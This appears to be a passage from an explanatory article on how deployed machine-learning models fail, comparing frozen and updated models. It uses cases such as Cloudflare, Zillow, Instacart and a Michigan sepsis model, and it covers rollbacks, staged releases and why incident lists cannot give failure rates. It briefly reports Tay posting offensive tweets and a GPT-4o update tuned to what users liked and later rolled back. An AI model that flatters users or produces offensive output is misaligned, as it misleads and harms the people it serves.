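| Zillow Offers | The market, and allegedly the offers | Disputed | Homes worth less than Zillow had paid | Closed the business | How much the model was to blame |
| Tay | Unknown | Less than 16 hours | Offensive tweets | Suspended the account | Whether it learned at all |
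| GPT-4o | Weights | About three days | User feedback and monitoring | Changed the prompt, then restored the old version | Which change mattered most |
| Cloudflare | A feature file | About an hour and a half | An automatic test | Bypassed some systems, then restored an old file | Why the file exceeded the limit |

Models can fail seriously whether or not they are updated. How quickly a model fails without updates depends on how fast conditions change. Google Flu Trends took years to fail, while Instacart's model took only days. A faulty update spreads as fast as the company distributes it. Cloudflare's five-minute update cycle helped it respond to new bots, but also spread a bad file across its network within minutes.

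Routine updates can be hard to recognise as the cause of a problem. If a company releases a new model twice a year, engineers will suspect it when complaints begin the same day. Cloudflare's system rebuilt its file up to 288 times a day, so a newly released file would not have seemed unusual.

Restoring an old version works only if that version still suits current conditions. It helped OpenAI and Cloudflare because their updates had caused their problems. It would probably not have helped the Michigan hospital, because an older sepsis model would have been used on the same new patients. After drift, an operator usually needs newer data, a temporary adjustment such as Instacart's thresholds, or a way to manage without the model.

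Temporary fixes can reduce the harm before a full repair is ready. OpenAI put a new prompt into effect before it had restored the old weights. At 13:05, Cloudflare had not yet found the faulty file, but it let two of its services bypass the newer traffic software and fall back to the older version, where the same fault did less damage.

A staged release also limits harm if people check for the right problem during each stage. If Cloudflare had sent every new file to 1% of its machines and waited five minutes before continuing, the bad file would have crashed some of them almost immediately. Software could then have stopped the release while most of the network kept working. The wait would have delayed Cloudflare's response to new bots by five minutes. OpenAI did test its update on a small group first, but it mostly measured whether users liked the answers. A longer trial with the same measures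 might have given the same favorable result.

Staff need an easy way to report problems that automatic measures miss. The nurses in Michigan and OpenAI's expert testers both noticed something wrong, but only the hospital acted on the warning at once. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals give clinicians a clear way to report concerns and monitor their models automatically. They also suggest a shadow stage before a hospital relies on a model in a new setting.

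### Why incident lists cannot give a failure rate

The cases above are not enough to calculate a failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of systems, the time they ran, or the number of updates they received. The cases include a few failures but not the number of systems that worked normally. Adding more cases would not solve this problem, because nobody has counted how many models are deployed or how often each one changes.

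Lists of incidents also miss many failures. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts submitted reports, so someone has to notice a failure before it can appear there. People readily notice an error page on thousands of websites, but a sales forecast that gets slightly worse every month may never reach the news. Smaller update faults can also go unlisted. OpenAI listed its September 2026 fix to how two GPT-6 models processed images in its changelog, but most companies do not publish a changelog for every model they run.

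Suppose 10,000 frozen models each have a 2% chance of failing in a year, and the public hears about 2% of the failures. About 200 models will fail, and about four of those failures will become public. Suppose another 1,000 models update automatically and each have a 1% chance of failing in a year, but the public hears about 80% of their failures because they are more visible. About ten of these models will fail, and about eight of those failures will become public. A list of public failures would then include twice as many from updating models as from frozen ones, even though each frozen model was twice as likely to fail.

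Counting reports instead of incidents would distort the result further, since one famous failure can generate many reports. The database has 28 reports on Tay (incident 6), including Microsoft's apology. Whoever compiles the counts also has to decide what caused each failure. Zillow's could be attributed to a stale model, a bad pricing rule or buying houses faster than the company could renovate them.

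Even when the number of failures is known, the failure rate depends on whether it is measured per update or per year of operation. At one file every five minutes, Cloudflare would produce about 105,000 files in a year. If one of them caused a major outage, the rate would be less than 0.001% per update, but one major outage per year. An engineer comparing this system with a model retrained once a year would need the yearly rate, because the automatic system has many more chances to fail.
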